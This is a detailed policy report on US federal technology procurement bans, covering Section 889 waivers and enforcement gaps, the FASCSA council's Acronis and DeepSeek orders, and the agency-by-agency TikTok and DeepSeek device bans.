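The Pentagon got its first waiver on August 12, 2020, the day before Part B took effect. Edwards (2020) reported in *DoD Gets Temporary Waiver of Contracting Ban for Vendors* that John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, sent it to Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of purchasing. The categories included maintenance services and non-electronic building materials, according to the Security Industry Association's *New Compliance Deadline for Sec. 889 (a)(1)(B)* (2020). The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) quotes the second waiver as allowing purchases that were low risk and necessary for the Pentagon's mission. AGC (2020), the builders' trade association, complained that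 the government had published no guidance on what "low risk" meant.

These waivers seem reasonable on security grounds. A company that sells boots to the Army and has a Hikvision camera in its warehouse is unlikely to give China a way into military networks. But the waivers also show how much Part B covered, since the government's largest buyer could not apply it to ordinary purchases on the day it took effect.

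In some countries every phone company uses Huawei or ZTE equipment, so USAID's contractors there could not make a call without violating Section 889. In September 2020, USAID told its partners that it had approval to extend its phone and internet waiver for two years (USAID 2020).

That waiver later caused a dispute over whether other agencies had to respect it. Q2 Impact worked for USAID in Egypt, which had no compliant phone network. In 2023 it applied for a place on a GSA list of approved service contractors. It disclosed that it used barred equipment, but only in Egypt under USAID's waiver, and promised to use none in its work for GSA. GSA removed it from the competition without scoring its proposal.

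GAO, which also hears complaints from losing bidders, sided with GSA in November 2024. According to Lim's summary for PubKGroup, GAO reasoned that waivers were granted on a "one-time basis" and that nothing in the FAR let one agency's waiver count in another's purchase. GAO also dismissed as speculation Q2 Impact's suggestion that rival firms working in the same region must have used the same networks and failed to say so.

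The company then sued in the Court of Federal Claims and won on the law. Judge Silfen (2025), in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States*, held that GSA had misread Section 889. She wrote that the words "one-time basis" apply to waivers from agency heads, and USAID's waiver came from the Director of National Intelligence. The government had a serious argument, since the FAR clause applies whether or not a company uses the equipment for federal work, but she noted that the same clause exempts equipment covered by a waiver. She also found that USAID's guidance, which had supported GSA's reading, did not bind the court.

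Until the court ruled in January 2025, GSA treated a use as disqualifying even though the Director of National Intelligence had approved it, and the company got into trouble because it had answered honestly about that use.

### Contractors certifying themselves

GSA's experience shows that a contractor's certification can prove little. The agency's shared contracts offer nearly 64 million products and services. To keep banned products out, it relied mainly on contractors' own statements and on a program called Robomod, which searched the online catalog for keywords about once a quarter.

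Between November 2018 and February 2022, the program flagged 2,787 items, and GSA judged 32 of them to be barred. The barred items were on 23 contracts, and on all 23 the contractor had certified that it neither sold nor used such products, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items* (2023). The count covers both Section 889 and the Kaspersky ban and includes modems, monitors and antivirus software. One reseller listed 21 kinds of barred antivirus software until March 2023, more than four years after the Kaspersky ban took effect, although GSA had changed its contract three times to remove them.

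The true number could be higher than 32 out of 64 million items, because a keyword search finds only products whose listings contain one of the search words. The auditors repeated GSA's search with the same words and found two more possible cases, including a video decoder from Dahua, though GSA later said that only one of the two was barred. The auditors also found that contractors had put 10 of the 32 items back in the catalog under slightly different part numbers. GSA concluded that only two of those 10 still contained barred software.

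The larger gap was with subsidiaries, which Section 889 had covered from the start. GSA did not begin looking for their products until February 2022, two and a half years after Part A took effect. By then it knew of more than 400 subsidiaries and affiliates. One had sold about $87,000 of goods through a GSA contract in fiscal year 2020, and GSA did not cancel the contract until March 2022.

The auditors examined 34 contracts closely and found barred items still on the price lists of four. They had chosen contracts that already looked suspect, so the 12 percent rate does not describe GSA's contracts in general. After GSA hid a product from its online store, it often took months to amend the contract. One contractor then took 140 days to update its price list, though the deadline was 30. GSA had no process for checking that contractors had updated their lists.

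The penalties were light. GSA's guidance suggested a letter of concern for each offense and, at the fourth, a warning that GSA would not renew the contract. GSA analysts also briefed 26 repeat offenders on the rules, but four still listed barred products afterward. GSA knew of at least one agency that had bought a barred item after the ban, but it did not track buyers and had no process for notifying them, so the number of agencies that bought such products is unknown. GSA accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations, which included notifying and refunding buyers and cancelling the contracts of repeat offenders.

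Some sellers lied about who made their equipment. In November 2019 the Justice Department charged Aventura Technologies, an American company, with selling Chinese-made security equipment as its own. Aventura pleaded guilty in 2024. According to GAO, the Treasury Department learned from the investigation that its own buildings contained prohibited cameras. Label checks and keyword searches cannot catch this kind of fraud.

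### What stayed in place

Because Section 889 did not require removal, the amount of barred equipment still in use depended on each department. GAO's 2026 review covered six departments with intelligence offices: Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury. Four reported no barred equipment on their computer networks. Energy found one possible device but doubted that the scan was right. Defense found three, blocked outside access to them and began removing them.

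In 2019 the Pentagon asked its components to list their video surveillance equipment, and they found more than 300 devices from the five companies named in Section 889 connected to its network. Over 40 percent of these were in secure spaces, which the department rated a high risk. At least 1,000 more were on separate networks. From March to May 2021, officials discussed what to do but could not agree, and they took no further action at the time.

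As of August 2025, the Pentagon did not know whether the devices on separate networks were still in use. One official thought most were probably gone, because outdoor cameras last about five years and Section 889 stopped the department from renewing repair contracts for them. If so, the purchase ban eventually cleared out most of the cameras, but it left them up for years when a removal order would have taken them down quickly. The department has since begun requiring its components to identify every device on the network and check it against security standards by September 30, 2026.

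The low counts from 2025 may miss some devices. GAO asked the departments to search for the five companies by name and left out their subsidiaries, because no authoritative public list of them exists. When the Pentagon included subsidiaries in 2019, along with other firms that had admitted selling barred products, its count of networked devices rose from just over 300 to about 1,500. A search by name might miss fewer routers than cameras, because other companies resell cameras under new brands unusually often. Scans also skip classified networks and phones that connect only occasionally.

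Two departments reported equipment they knew about and used off their networks. The Justice Department had phones for work abroad. It forbids agents to connect them to its networks and tells them to avoid discussing sensitive operations on them. The Treasury Department had old analog cameras in one building and was buying replacements.

### Agencies and their own supply chains

Part B required contractors to know what equipment they used, but most large civilian agencies had not adopted basic practices for managing their own supply chain risks. In December 2020, four months after Part B took effect, GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Take Urgent Action to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2020) assessed 23 of these agencies against seven such practices, including putting an executive in charge, reviewing suppliers before buying from them and checking for counterfeits. None of the 23 had fully adopted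 all seven, and 14 had adopted none.

Only six agencies had adopted the most common practice, and no more than three had adopted any one of the others. Nineteen agencies had no method for documenting their supply chains, according to ITPro's *GAO slams federal agencies for IT supply chain risk*. An agency without such a method has little information to help it find a particular supplier's parts when told to do so.

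Several agencies told GAO that they were waiting for guidance from the Federal Acquisition Security Council. GAO rejected this explanation because the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published guidance in 2015 and the Office of Management and Budget had required agencies to manage supply chain risks since 2016. GAO made 145 recommendations. Seventeen agencies agreed with all those addressed to them, and one disagreed with all of its own.

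Two years later, in December 2022, 130 of the 145 recommendations were still open, and no agency had implemented all of its recommendations, according to GAO's *Challenges in Establishing a Comprehensive Cybersecurity Strategy and Performing Effective Oversight*. That is the most recent count. GAO's *Cybersecurity High-Risk Update* (2024) gives a figure only for a wider group of recommendations on cybersecurity strategy and oversight, of which 170 out of 396 were open in May 2024. The Pentagon was not among the 23 agencies. A separate GAO review made three recommendations to it, all to set dates for finishing the practices it had not yet completed.

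The open recommendations mean that most agencies enforced Section 889 without the records that would have made the job easier, and so relied on what their contractors told them. They do not prove that any agency was buying Huawei equipment.

### The same companies under other rules

While Congress was restricting what agencies could buy from Huawei and ZTE, the Commerce Department was deciding what American companies could sell to them, and it changed its policy more than once. In April 2018 it banned American exports to ZTE for seven years because the company had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE soon halted its main operations. Commerce lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. Senators tried to restore the ban through the defense bill that included Section 889, but the final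 act, signed in August, kept only the restrictions on government purchases.

In May 2019, Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. Within days, the department issued a temporary general license that let companies keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones for 90 days. Many rural American carriers ran on Huawei equipment and needed the updates. Commerce kept extending the license until August 13, 2020, which happened to be the day Part B took effect.

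Commerce continued to approve individual licenses after that. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved 113 for Huawei's suppliers, worth about $61 billion, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. That was the most the suppliers could ship under the licenses, and they probably sold much less. In 2024 Commerce revoked some of the licenses, including those that let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.

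The two policies do not strictly contradict each other. A Huawei router in a federal office might let China spy on that office, while an American chip in a Huawei laptop does not create that risk. Export controls are meant to limit what Huawei can build, and Commerce weighed that goal against the suppliers' lost income. Still, an American chipmaker could hold a license to sell to Huawei and lose its federal contracts for using a Huawei router.

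In November 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet carriers, barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei and ZTE equipment. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2021. In March 2020 Congress told the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers for removing and replacing equipment they had already installed, which became known as "rip and replace".

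Unlike Section 889, the FCC's program required carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and helped pay for it, but the funding fell short. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and in July 2022 the FCC approved $4.98 billion, which was $3.08 billion more than it had. It could pay only about 40 cents for each approved dollar. Carriers had a year to finish after their first payment, and many asked for more time because they could not afford the rest of the work. In May 2024 the FCC's chair warned Congress that some might leave the program or shut down parts of their networks.

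In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, to be repaid from an auction of radio spectrum. By then, almost five years after Congress ordered the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment, some rural carriers were still using it while they waited for the money to replace it.

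## The Federal Acquisition Security Council and its first order, 2018 to 2025

Congress dealt with Kaspersky and Huawei by naming them in statutes. In December 2018, four months after Section 889 became law, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which created a standing procedure that officials could use against any technology vendor. The act put the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) at the center of that procedure and gave individual agency heads a separate power. Officials published the first order based on a council recommendation almost seven years later. It named Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and cybersecurity software, and covered only intelligence agencies and the systems that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

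### What Congress wanted to fix

The government had usually handled suspect suppliers one at a time. In the preamble to its final rule, the Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) called these efforts "ad hoc" and said single agencies or small groups had made them. As a result, some agencies dropped Kaspersky's software after classified warnings, years before the rest.

FASCSA requires agencies to give the council information when it asks and whenever they have a reasonable basis to believe that a supplier or product poses a substantial risk. CISA collects the information and passes it on. Companies and private citizens can contribute voluntarily.

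The act covers information technology (including cloud services), telecommunications equipment, the handling of sensitive unclassified federal data, and anything with information technology embedded in it. One commenter asked the council to exempt ordinary commercial products so that agencies would not lose access to new technology. The council refused because commercial products are so widespread that attackers often look for weaknesses in them.

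### From referral to order

A senior official from the White House Office of Management and Budget chairs the council. The other members come from GSA, Homeland Security, CISA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and its counterintelligence center, the Justice Department, the FBI, the Pentagon, the NSA, the Commerce Department, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The chair can add more agencies.

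A case can start with a referral from a member, a written request from the head of any agency, or a tip from anyone the council finds credible. Some commenters feared that companies would use tips to sabotage competitors. The council replied that it could check tips with the government's own investigators and intelligence agencies. It also declined to guarantee informants confidentiality, because a guarantee would remove one deterrent to false reports and could make it harder for the accused company to respond.

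The council then weighs the risk using factors listed in its rule, including the product's access to data and systems, where agencies use it, whether it sends data abroad, and whether the company or the government could reduce the danger. The council also considers ties to a foreign government and the laws of any country where the company operates. Such laws had been one of Homeland Security's main arguments against Kaspersky. Foreign ownership alone is not enough for an order. The council does not have to tell the company about the review. When a commenter asked for notice at the outset, the council answered that national security might weigh against alerting a company that early.

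If the council decides to act, it writes a recommendation. Under Title 41 (Public Contracts) of the U.S. Code, the recommendation must identify the company or product, define the scope of the proposed order, summarize the risk assessment, and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The council's rule also requires the summary to include any significant contrary evidence.

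The council must then send the company a notice with the criteria it relied on and as much of the evidence as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The company has 30 days to reply. Where practicable, the council may also tell the company what changes might persuade it to withdraw the recommendation. If the council withdraws it, officials keep the matter confidential. One commenter wanted hearings, access to the government's evidence through discovery, and a right to counsel. The council refused, arguing that these would slow its work and raise its cost while threats to federal systems continued.

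A recommendation that survives the reply goes to three officials, each of whom may act on it or not:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies.
- The Secretary of Defense decides for the Pentagon and for national security systems across the government, except those that hold sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is classified information about intelligence sources and methods.
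- The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies and for SCI systems.

A ban is governmentwide only if all three officials issue orders, so a single recommendation can lead to a ban at the CIA but not at the Department of Agriculture, even if nobody disputes the facts. The official who issues an order must notify the company and Congress, and also sets the limits on the order's release. The council's interim rule required agencies to get the council's approval before making an order public, but the final rule dropped that requirement.

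### Section 4713: one agency head acting alone

The same act created Section 4713 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, which lets the head of any agency exclude a vendor without a council recommendation. The Pentagon invoked it against Anthropic in March 2026. The agency head can reject a bidder that fails a supply chain requirement or scores badly on supply chain risk, find that a company is not a responsible supplier, or keep it out of subcontracts. Inside Global Tech's *Jumping to Exclusions* (2019) explains that the decision can cover one purchase or a whole class of purchases. The section applies only when supply chain risk is part of the purchase, for example through a requirement in the solicitation or a clause in the contract.

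The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first find a significant supply chain risk and jointly recommend the exclusion. They must consider any risk assessment the council has made available. The agency must then notify the company, share as much of the basis as national security permits, and give it 30 days to respond. After considering the response, the agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must also notify Congress and summarize the reasons.

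The statute lets an agency exclude a company before sending the notices if the agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The agency must still have the joint recommendation and the written findings. It must also send the notices as soon as practicable, consider the company's answer and change the decision if the answer warrants it.

| | Order on the council's recommendation | Section 4713 |
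|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence, each for its own part of the government | The head of one agency |
| Reach | All the agencies and systems under that official | That agency's own purchases |
| Products already installed | A removal order takes them out | Agencies may keep them |
| The company's reply | Within 30 days, before any order | Within 30 days, before the decision or, in urgent cases, after it |
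| Court | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice | The same |

The U.S. Code allows a company to challenge the use of either power by petitioning the D.C. Circuit, which can set the measure aside if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional or beyond the official's authority. Apart from ordinary contract disputes, the act rules out every other kind of review, including bid protests. Kaspersky and Huawei both began their cases in trial courts, but a company challenging either of these measures cannot.

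### Five years of writing rules

The council took 20 months to publish its first rule, an interim one, on September 1, 2020. Six organizations or individuals commented on it. The final rule, published on August 26, 2021, largely kept the substance but added a waiver procedure and more protection for confidential information that companies submit. That year Federal News Network described the council as "emerging from behind its Wizard of Oz curtain" and as the one body that could bring the government's scattered supply chain efforts together.

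Contracts still had no clause requiring contractors to obey an order. The agencies that write the FAR published one in October 2023, and it took effect on December 4. They skipped the usual advance comment period, arguing that an official could issue an order at any time and that, without a common rule, each agency would have to write its own clauses, with inconsistent results. They acknowledged in the Federal Register that the rule had taken several years to draft because the requirement was new and complex and involved many agencies.

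The rule has three parts. The first requires a bidder either to represent, after a reasonable inquiry, that it is not offering or using anything prohibited by an applicable order, or to disclose the product. The second forbids contractors to supply or use such products under the contract and requires them to search the government's vendor database for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that finds a prohibited product must report it within three business days and, within ten more, explain what it has done about it. The third covers shared contracts, such as GSA's, where the agency making each purchase decides which bans apply.

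These clauses apply even to small purchases and off-the-shelf goods. The agencies expected the rule to cost the public about $105 million a year, although nobody had yet issued an order. They based that estimate on similar bans, and for small businesses they assumed that 3 percent would discover they had delivered a prohibited product.

Congress originally gave the council authority for five years. That authority would have ended in December 2023, less than three weeks after the clauses took effect, but Congress extended it to the end of 2033.

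### The Acronis order

The order against Acronis bars the company and its affiliates from all intelligence community purchases. It also requires the removal of Acronis products from intelligence agencies' information systems and from sensitive compartmented information (SCI) systems. The order has no end date.

Sources disagree about when the order became public. Mayer Brown (2025) and Inside Government Contracts give September 15, 2025, while Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) gives September 18. National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025) explains that officials created the database entry on September 15 and published it on September 18. The order had taken effect about two months earlier. The entry, which Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduced, lists July 11 as the active date.

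Nobody has publicly explained the two-month gap. Judging only from the dates, officials may have waited for Acronis's 60 days to sue to run out. If they notified the company on July 11, that period would have ended on September 9, six days before they created the entry. Contractors on intelligence work could not have learned about the ban from the public database that summer.

The order gives no public reason. The entry cites "information as was relayed to Acronis" in the council's notice to the company. It also lists a source of further information, a dashboard on a top-secret government network run by the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that operates American spy satellites. Contractors with the right clearance and access could read more there than Acronis's other customers could. Backup software has to read everything it copies, so a hostile supplier could do a lot of harm with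 it, but the public record does not show whether that was the government's concern or what evidence it had.

Homeland Security published its three general reasons for acting against Kaspersky, so outsiders could argue with them. In this case, outsiders cannot judge the danger or the quality of the council's work. Neither can a civilian agency deciding whether to follow the intelligence agencies, unless officials share the evidence with it privately.

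### How far the ban spread

GSA is not an intelligence agency, but on September 18 it announced that it had removed Acronis products from GSA Advantage, its online store. It also planned to amend its main shared contracts to remove them. According to Morgan Lewis, GSA told contractors to check their catalogs and plan regular communication with their subcontractors about such orders.

The act did not require GSA to do this, because the ban was not governmentwide. GSA instead used an option in the purchasing rule, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley. An agency that manages a shared contract can apply orders to the whole contract, in which case it selects "yes" for orders from all three officials. The FAR's drafters preferred this method because other agencies can buy from the contract without checking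 which bans apply to them. As a result, an order written for intelligence agencies can prevent every agency that uses the contract from buying a product through it.

The effect on a particular office depends on who it is and how it buys:

| Who wants Acronis software | What happened after September 2025 |
|---|---|
| The CIA, or the FBI's intelligence branch | It may not buy the software and must remove any it has |
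| Any agency, on a system that holds SCI | It must remove the software from that system |
| The Agriculture Department, through GSA's main shared contracts | It cannot buy the software, because GSA is taking it off those contracts |
| The Agriculture Department, through a contract of its own | It may buy the software, unless the department chooses to apply the order |
| The Agriculture Department, with a copy it already runs | It may keep using the copy |

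The Agriculture Department could still use its own contract because civilian contracts normally apply only Homeland Security's orders, and Homeland Security had published none against Acronis. The department could choose to apply the Director of National Intelligence's orders too. Inside Government Contracts points out that the rule does not explicitly forbid an agency to adopt another official's order. The office requesting the purchase would tell its contracting officer to use the version of the clause that lists the three kinds of order separately, and to select "yes" for the Director's.

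Bans spread easily this way, perhaps too easily from the company's point of view. The company has 30 days to contest a recommendation before the Director of National Intelligence acts on it. An agency that adopts the order later can rely on that process, and the purchasing rule does not give the company another chance to reply. GSA's decision probably cost Acronis more civilian business than the order itself, which did not cover civilian agencies' ordinary systems.

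Contractors whose contracts include the FASCSA clause must report any Acronis product they have supplied or used, even before an amendment makes the ban binding on them, and an agency may respond by ending the contract. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, a bidder that wrongly states that it uses no prohibited product risks liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of false statements.

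The rule does not define what it means to use a product in performing a contract. If an engineering firm backs up all its office computers with Acronis, and one of them holds drafts for an intelligence agency, it is unclear whether the firm has used Acronis on that contract. Lawyers at Sheppard, Mullin, Richter & Hampton, writing in the National Law Review, could only advise clients to balance the risks until the FAR's drafters clarified this. The rule was still interim when the order appeared. In June 2026 the drafters proposed changes to the parts of the FAR that contain these clauses, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026).

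GSA now automatically hides products covered by FASCSA orders from its store, as it does with Kaspersky and Section 889 products, and later works with contractors to remove them from contracts. Under the earlier bans, removing products from contracts often took months.

The order could also affect the private market. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services it considers security risks, and it must base additions on four sources, which include the council and the Director of National Intelligence. Wiley's lawyers thought the FCC might add Acronis if it decided that the company's products count as communications equipment or services.

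### Inaction or caution

Several of the law firms expected more orders to follow. As of December 2026, the Acronis order still appears to be the only public order issued through the council's procedure. The total may be higher, because officials can withhold orders from publication and contracting officers can write unpublished ones directly into solicitations.

The council arguably failed. Congress created it so that the government could act on a dangerous supplier without a new statute each time, but in almost seven years it produced only one public order, which named one company and applied to one part of the government. Several agencies told congressional auditors in 2020 that they were waiting for the council's guidance before managing their own supply chain risks. By 2024 some in Congress wanted a more direct role. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Federal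 Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2024* (2024) would have created a category of companies, "covered sources of concern", that Congress could designate by statute.

The Acronis order also did little to fix the problem the Kaspersky case had exposed. Intelligence agencies again had the classified evidence and a duty to act, while civilian agencies had neither an order nor a public explanation. GSA's removal of Acronis narrowed the difference for new purchases but did not affect copies civilian agencies already had.

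The other reading is that a council with this much power should use it rarely. An order can affect many of the roughly 94,000 companies that win federal contracts in a typical year, and it can damage a company that never sees all the evidence against it. One commenter warned that even a review might put companies on an informal blacklist. The council replied that it had seen no evidence of this, promised to weigh an order's burden against its benefit, and said it "would not lightly recommend" a very expensive one. The public may also never hear of some of the council's successes. If a company fixes a problem after receiving a notice, the council can withdraw its recommendation without publicity. It can also warn agencies about a supplier without recommending an order.

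Most of the first five years went into writing rules, so caution does not explain the period very well. The FAR's drafters blamed the delay on the complexity of the task and the number of agencies involved, and did not say that anyone was holding back orders to protect companies. The missing contract clause only partly excuses the delay, because agencies must obey a removal order directly and officials did not need the clause to remove a product from the government's own systems.

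The lack of published orders in the 19 months between the clauses taking effect and the Acronis order is harder to explain. Officials had every tool they needed by then, so the reason could be restraint, a shortage of strong cases, secret orders or neglect. The council must report on its activities to congressional committees every December, so those committees are better placed than the public to know the reason.

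## TikTok and DeepSeek: bans made agency by agency, 2019 to 2025

While the Federal Acquisition Security Council was still writing rules and waiting for its first case, agencies acted on their own against two popular Chinese products. They began barring TikTok, ByteDance's video app, from government phones in 2019, and they began barring DeepSeek's AI model within days of its release in January 2025. Central rules followed about three years later for TikTok and eighteen months later for DeepSeek.

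### The first TikTok bans

TikTok is free and employees installed it themselves, so rules about purchasing would have done little. Officials worried that ByteDance, a Beijing company subject to Chinese intelligence law, could pass data from government phones to the Chinese state. Because an agency owns its phones, it can ban an app from them without a statute or a finding against the company.

The Navy and the Army barred TikTok from government devices in December 2019. By early 2023 the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments had banned it too, according to Good Morning America's *Biden admin gives federal agencies 30 days to ban TikTok*. FCW's *White House to officially ban TikTok from government devices within 30 days* (2023) reported that dozens of states had restricted the app on their own devices before Congress acted. Each ban covered only the devices of the government or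 department that issued it.

### The 2022 act and the 30-day instruction

In December 2022 Congress put the No TikTok on Government Devices Act into a large spending law. The act gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to write removal standards for every executive agency. OMB's director, Young (2023), in *“No TikTok on Government Devices” Implementation Guidance*, set three deadlines:

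- Within 30 days, agencies had to find the app, remove it, prevent new installations and block internet traffic to it from their equipment.
- Within 90 days, they had to stop using contracts that might require the app, or rewrite them.
- Within 120 days, they had to put the ban into new solicitations, and into extensions of existing contracts, where contractors might use information technology.

The 2017 Kaspersky directive gave agencies a date to start removing software but no deadline for finishing. Young set one, and each agency's chief information officer had to sign a notice that the work was complete.

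The act allowed exceptions for law enforcement, such as using TikTok to pursue a suspect, and for national security and security research. An agency head or a delegate had to approve each exception, which could cover only a specific program and last no more than a year at a time. The app had to be critical to the mission, with no workable alternative. Agencies had to report how many exceptions they had granted, though intelligence activities were exempt from reporting.

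The contract clause followed on June 2, 2023. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Federal Acquisition Circular 2023–04; Introduction* (2023) explains that the clause is less burdensome than Section 889 because contractors do not have to examine their supply chains or report what they find. The drafters expected most companies to already have tools that could block an app. But contractors must pass the clause on to all their subcontractors, which Part B of Section 889 does not require.

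The act covered only TikTok and its successors. Young told agencies suspicious of other apps to send their evidence to the Federal Acquisition Security Council. The House of Representatives, which the act did not bind, had barred TikTok from its devices in December 2022. In 2024 it began removing ByteDance's other apps, including the video editor CapCut, according to Roll Call's *House to block, remove ByteDance apps from official devices* (2024).

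### The White House account

The White House opened a TikTok account on August 19, 2025, while ByteDance still owned the app. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the administration wanted to reach "as many audiences and platforms as possible" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Launches TikTok Account as US Sale Remains Uncertain*, 2025).

Michael Warren argued in The Dispatch's *The White House's Troubling Foray Onto TikTok* that the account probably broke the 2022 act, which covers the Executive Office of the President. He asked who was posting and on what devices, but Leavitt's reply addressed neither question. The case for a violation is circumstantial, because staff could have complied by using private phones off government networks. They could also have claimed an exception, though it is hard to see how promotional videos would qualify as law enforcement or national security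 work.

The account had no legal effect. Young's instruction stayed in force for another year, and a contractor's employee still could not keep TikTok on a phone used for federal work. The account made the ban look optional at the top of government, but other departments seem not to have taken it as permission. Several opened accounts on July 21, 2026, after the Justice Department published a legal opinion allowing it, according to NOTUS's *Federal Employees Can Use TikTok Again*.

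That opinion came from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law means. In January 2026 ByteDance had transferred TikTok's American service to a joint venture and kept 19.9 percent of it. The act bars apps "developed or provided" by ByteDance or by an entity that ByteDance owns. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), the lawyers concluded that the new TikTok is neither:

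- The joint venture now provides the service, and it is retraining the recommendation algorithm, so ByteDance no longer counts as the developer.
- To "own" a company means to control it. A 2024 law that forced ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a nationwide ban allows foreign stakes below 20 percent, and the lawyers thought Congress had meant the same thing in both laws.

The government lawyers acknowledged that Congress may have wanted a stricter rule for government phones, since the 2024 law has an exception for a sale and the 2022 act has none. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* made the same argument and added that the current app is plainly a successor to the old one, because users never had to download a new one. The opinion also relies heavily on a letter from the joint venture's own general counsel for facts about who controls the data. It is advice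 within the executive branch, and a court could read the 2022 act differently.

OMB's next director, Vought (2026), withdrew Young's instruction on August 10, 2026 in a three-sentence memo, *Rescission of M-23-13*. The next day, Bell (2026), in *Government workers can officially waste time scrolling TikTok again*, reported that government workers could use the app again. The contract clause defines TikTok in the same words as the act, so the lawyers' reading would seem to let contractors use the app too, but their opinion addressed only government staff and devices. Agencies may still forbid the app for their own reasons. Former officials told FedScoop that such policies have traditionally varied by agency, which was the case before 2022.

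### DeepSeek, from January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. The company offered it through a website and a phone app that run on servers in China. It also published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model like this, run it on their own computers and alter it.

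| Date | Who | Form of the ban | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 24, 2025 | Navy | Email to personnel | Any use, for work or privately |
| Late January 2025 | Pentagon | Network block | DeepSeek's website |
| Late January 2025 | House of Representatives | Notice to offices | Official use |
| January 31, 2025 | NASA | Memo and network block | Agency devices, networks and data |
| January 31, 2025 | Texas | Governor's order | State devices |
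| February 10, 2025 | New York | Governor's directive | State devices and networks |
| February 11, 2025 | Virginia | Executive order | State equipment and wireless networks |
| By March 2025 | Commerce Department | Email to staff | Government devices |
| December 2025 | Congress | Statute | Intelligence agencies' national security systems |
| July 24, 2026 | Homeland Security | FASCSA order | Civilian agencies' purchases and systems |

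Governors acted first in Texas, New York and Virginia, while legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills covering DeepSeek and other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* applied to contractors as well as employees and gave them until February 12, the day after the governor signed it, to delete the DeepSeek app.

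The form of a ban determined what it could stop. A ban sent by email works only if people read and obey it. A network block stops access over the building's network, but employees can still use their phones' data connections. A device rule covers an employee's phone but not their home computer.

### The bills and the 2026 order

In 2025 senators proposed extending the TikTok approach to DeepSeek. Their bill, S. 765, would have given OMB 60 days to write removal standards in consultation with the same four officials, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. Its definition also followed the 2022 act, with High-Flyer replacing ByteDance. The bill does not appear to have passed. A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep all AI models from foreign adversaries off federal systems. In October 2026 its sponsor, Representative John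 Moolenaar, was still describing what it would do "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The one measure in the table that Congress enacted, in December 2025, covered only intelligence agencies' national security systems.

The executive branch also hesitated. In June 2026 it held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to sources cited in Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Five weeks later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek on the council's recommendation. The order did not become public until October 19. Until then, the Acronis order had been the only public one issued through the council's procedure.

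Mullin told civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek immediately and to remove its products or seek an exception. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), an agency had 60 days to ask CISA for an exception and, as with other FASCSA orders, needed a compelling justification. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they had expired four weeks before the public learned of the order. The order excludes national security systems, as the Kaspersky directive did.

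### Barring a model that anyone can copy

The DeepSeek bans were the first federal bans to cover a product that anyone could lawfully copy and run without the maker's involvement. Microsoft and Amazon offered DeepSeek's R1 model on their cloud services within two weeks of its release. When the Pentagon blocked DeepSeek's website, its staff could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an authorized platform that did not connect to Chinese servers, according to the platform's founder.

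Most of the 2025 bans did not cover such copies. Virginia's order applied to applications "developed by DeepSeek", and an American company's product containing DeepSeek's weights arguably was not developed by DeepSeek. S. 765 had a similar weakness. The Office of Legal Counsel later reasoned that ByteDance was no longer the developer of TikTok because the joint venture had retrained the algorithm. A company that retrained DeepSeek's weights on its own data could make the same argument.

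A civilian agency might subscribe to a document-summarizing tool from an American firm that runs a modified DeepSeek model in an American data center. The agency pays DeepSeek nothing, so purchasing records would not show the model. The tool sends no traffic to China, so a network block would not stop it. A search for the name "DeepSeek" would also miss the model if the firm has renamed it.

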